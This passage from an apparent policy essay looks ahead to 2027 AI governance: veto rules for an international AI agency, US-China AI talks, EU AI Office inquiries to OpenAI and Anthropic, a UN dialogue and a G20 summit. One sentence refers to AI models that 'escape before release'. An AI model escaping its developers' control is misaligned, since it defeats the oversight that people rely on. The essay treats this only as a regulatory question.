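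Most of these safeguards make the regime weaker as well as safer. If the United States and China could each veto a penalty, neither would need to fear the agency or obey it. A sensible compromise would give them no veto over inspections or the publication of their results, but require a very large majority for any penalty. The agency could then expose a superpower's violation even if it couldn't punish it. A right of appeal for individuals and companies, which Kadi lacked, would weaken the regime least and ought to exist before its first emergency.

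### What to watch in 2027

The first test of the AI talks between the United States and China may come in January 2027, when their trade truce will run out unless they renew it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the two governments extended the truce by two months beyond 10 November 2026. If the AI talks continue after the truce fails, that would be good evidence that both governments value the talks for their own sake. A real warning through the incident channel would be stronger evidence, though the public might not hear of it.

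The EU's AI Office has to decide what to do with the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. A formal investigation would test whether the AI Act applies to models that escape before release, and whether the Commission would hold firm if Trump threatened tariffs. The gigafactories are due in the same year. If they open late or with fewer chips than planned, the case for a joint frontier model will be much weaker.

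The second UN Dialogue, in May, will be a test mainly for China. If China offered to let outsiders verify tests of Chinese models, the American government would find the offer hard to dismiss. We would learn nothing new if China only expressed general support for the UN.

The G20 summit in Manchester in November will show what the other members do if the United States refuses limits on AI. They faced a similar refusal in Hamburg in 2017, after Trump announced that he would leave the Paris climate agreement. The other members called the agreement irreversible and recorded the American position separately, which preserved the agreement but did not cut American emissions. The Manchester text will matter more if the governments that sign it also promise to require outside testing of any AI model sold in their own countries.
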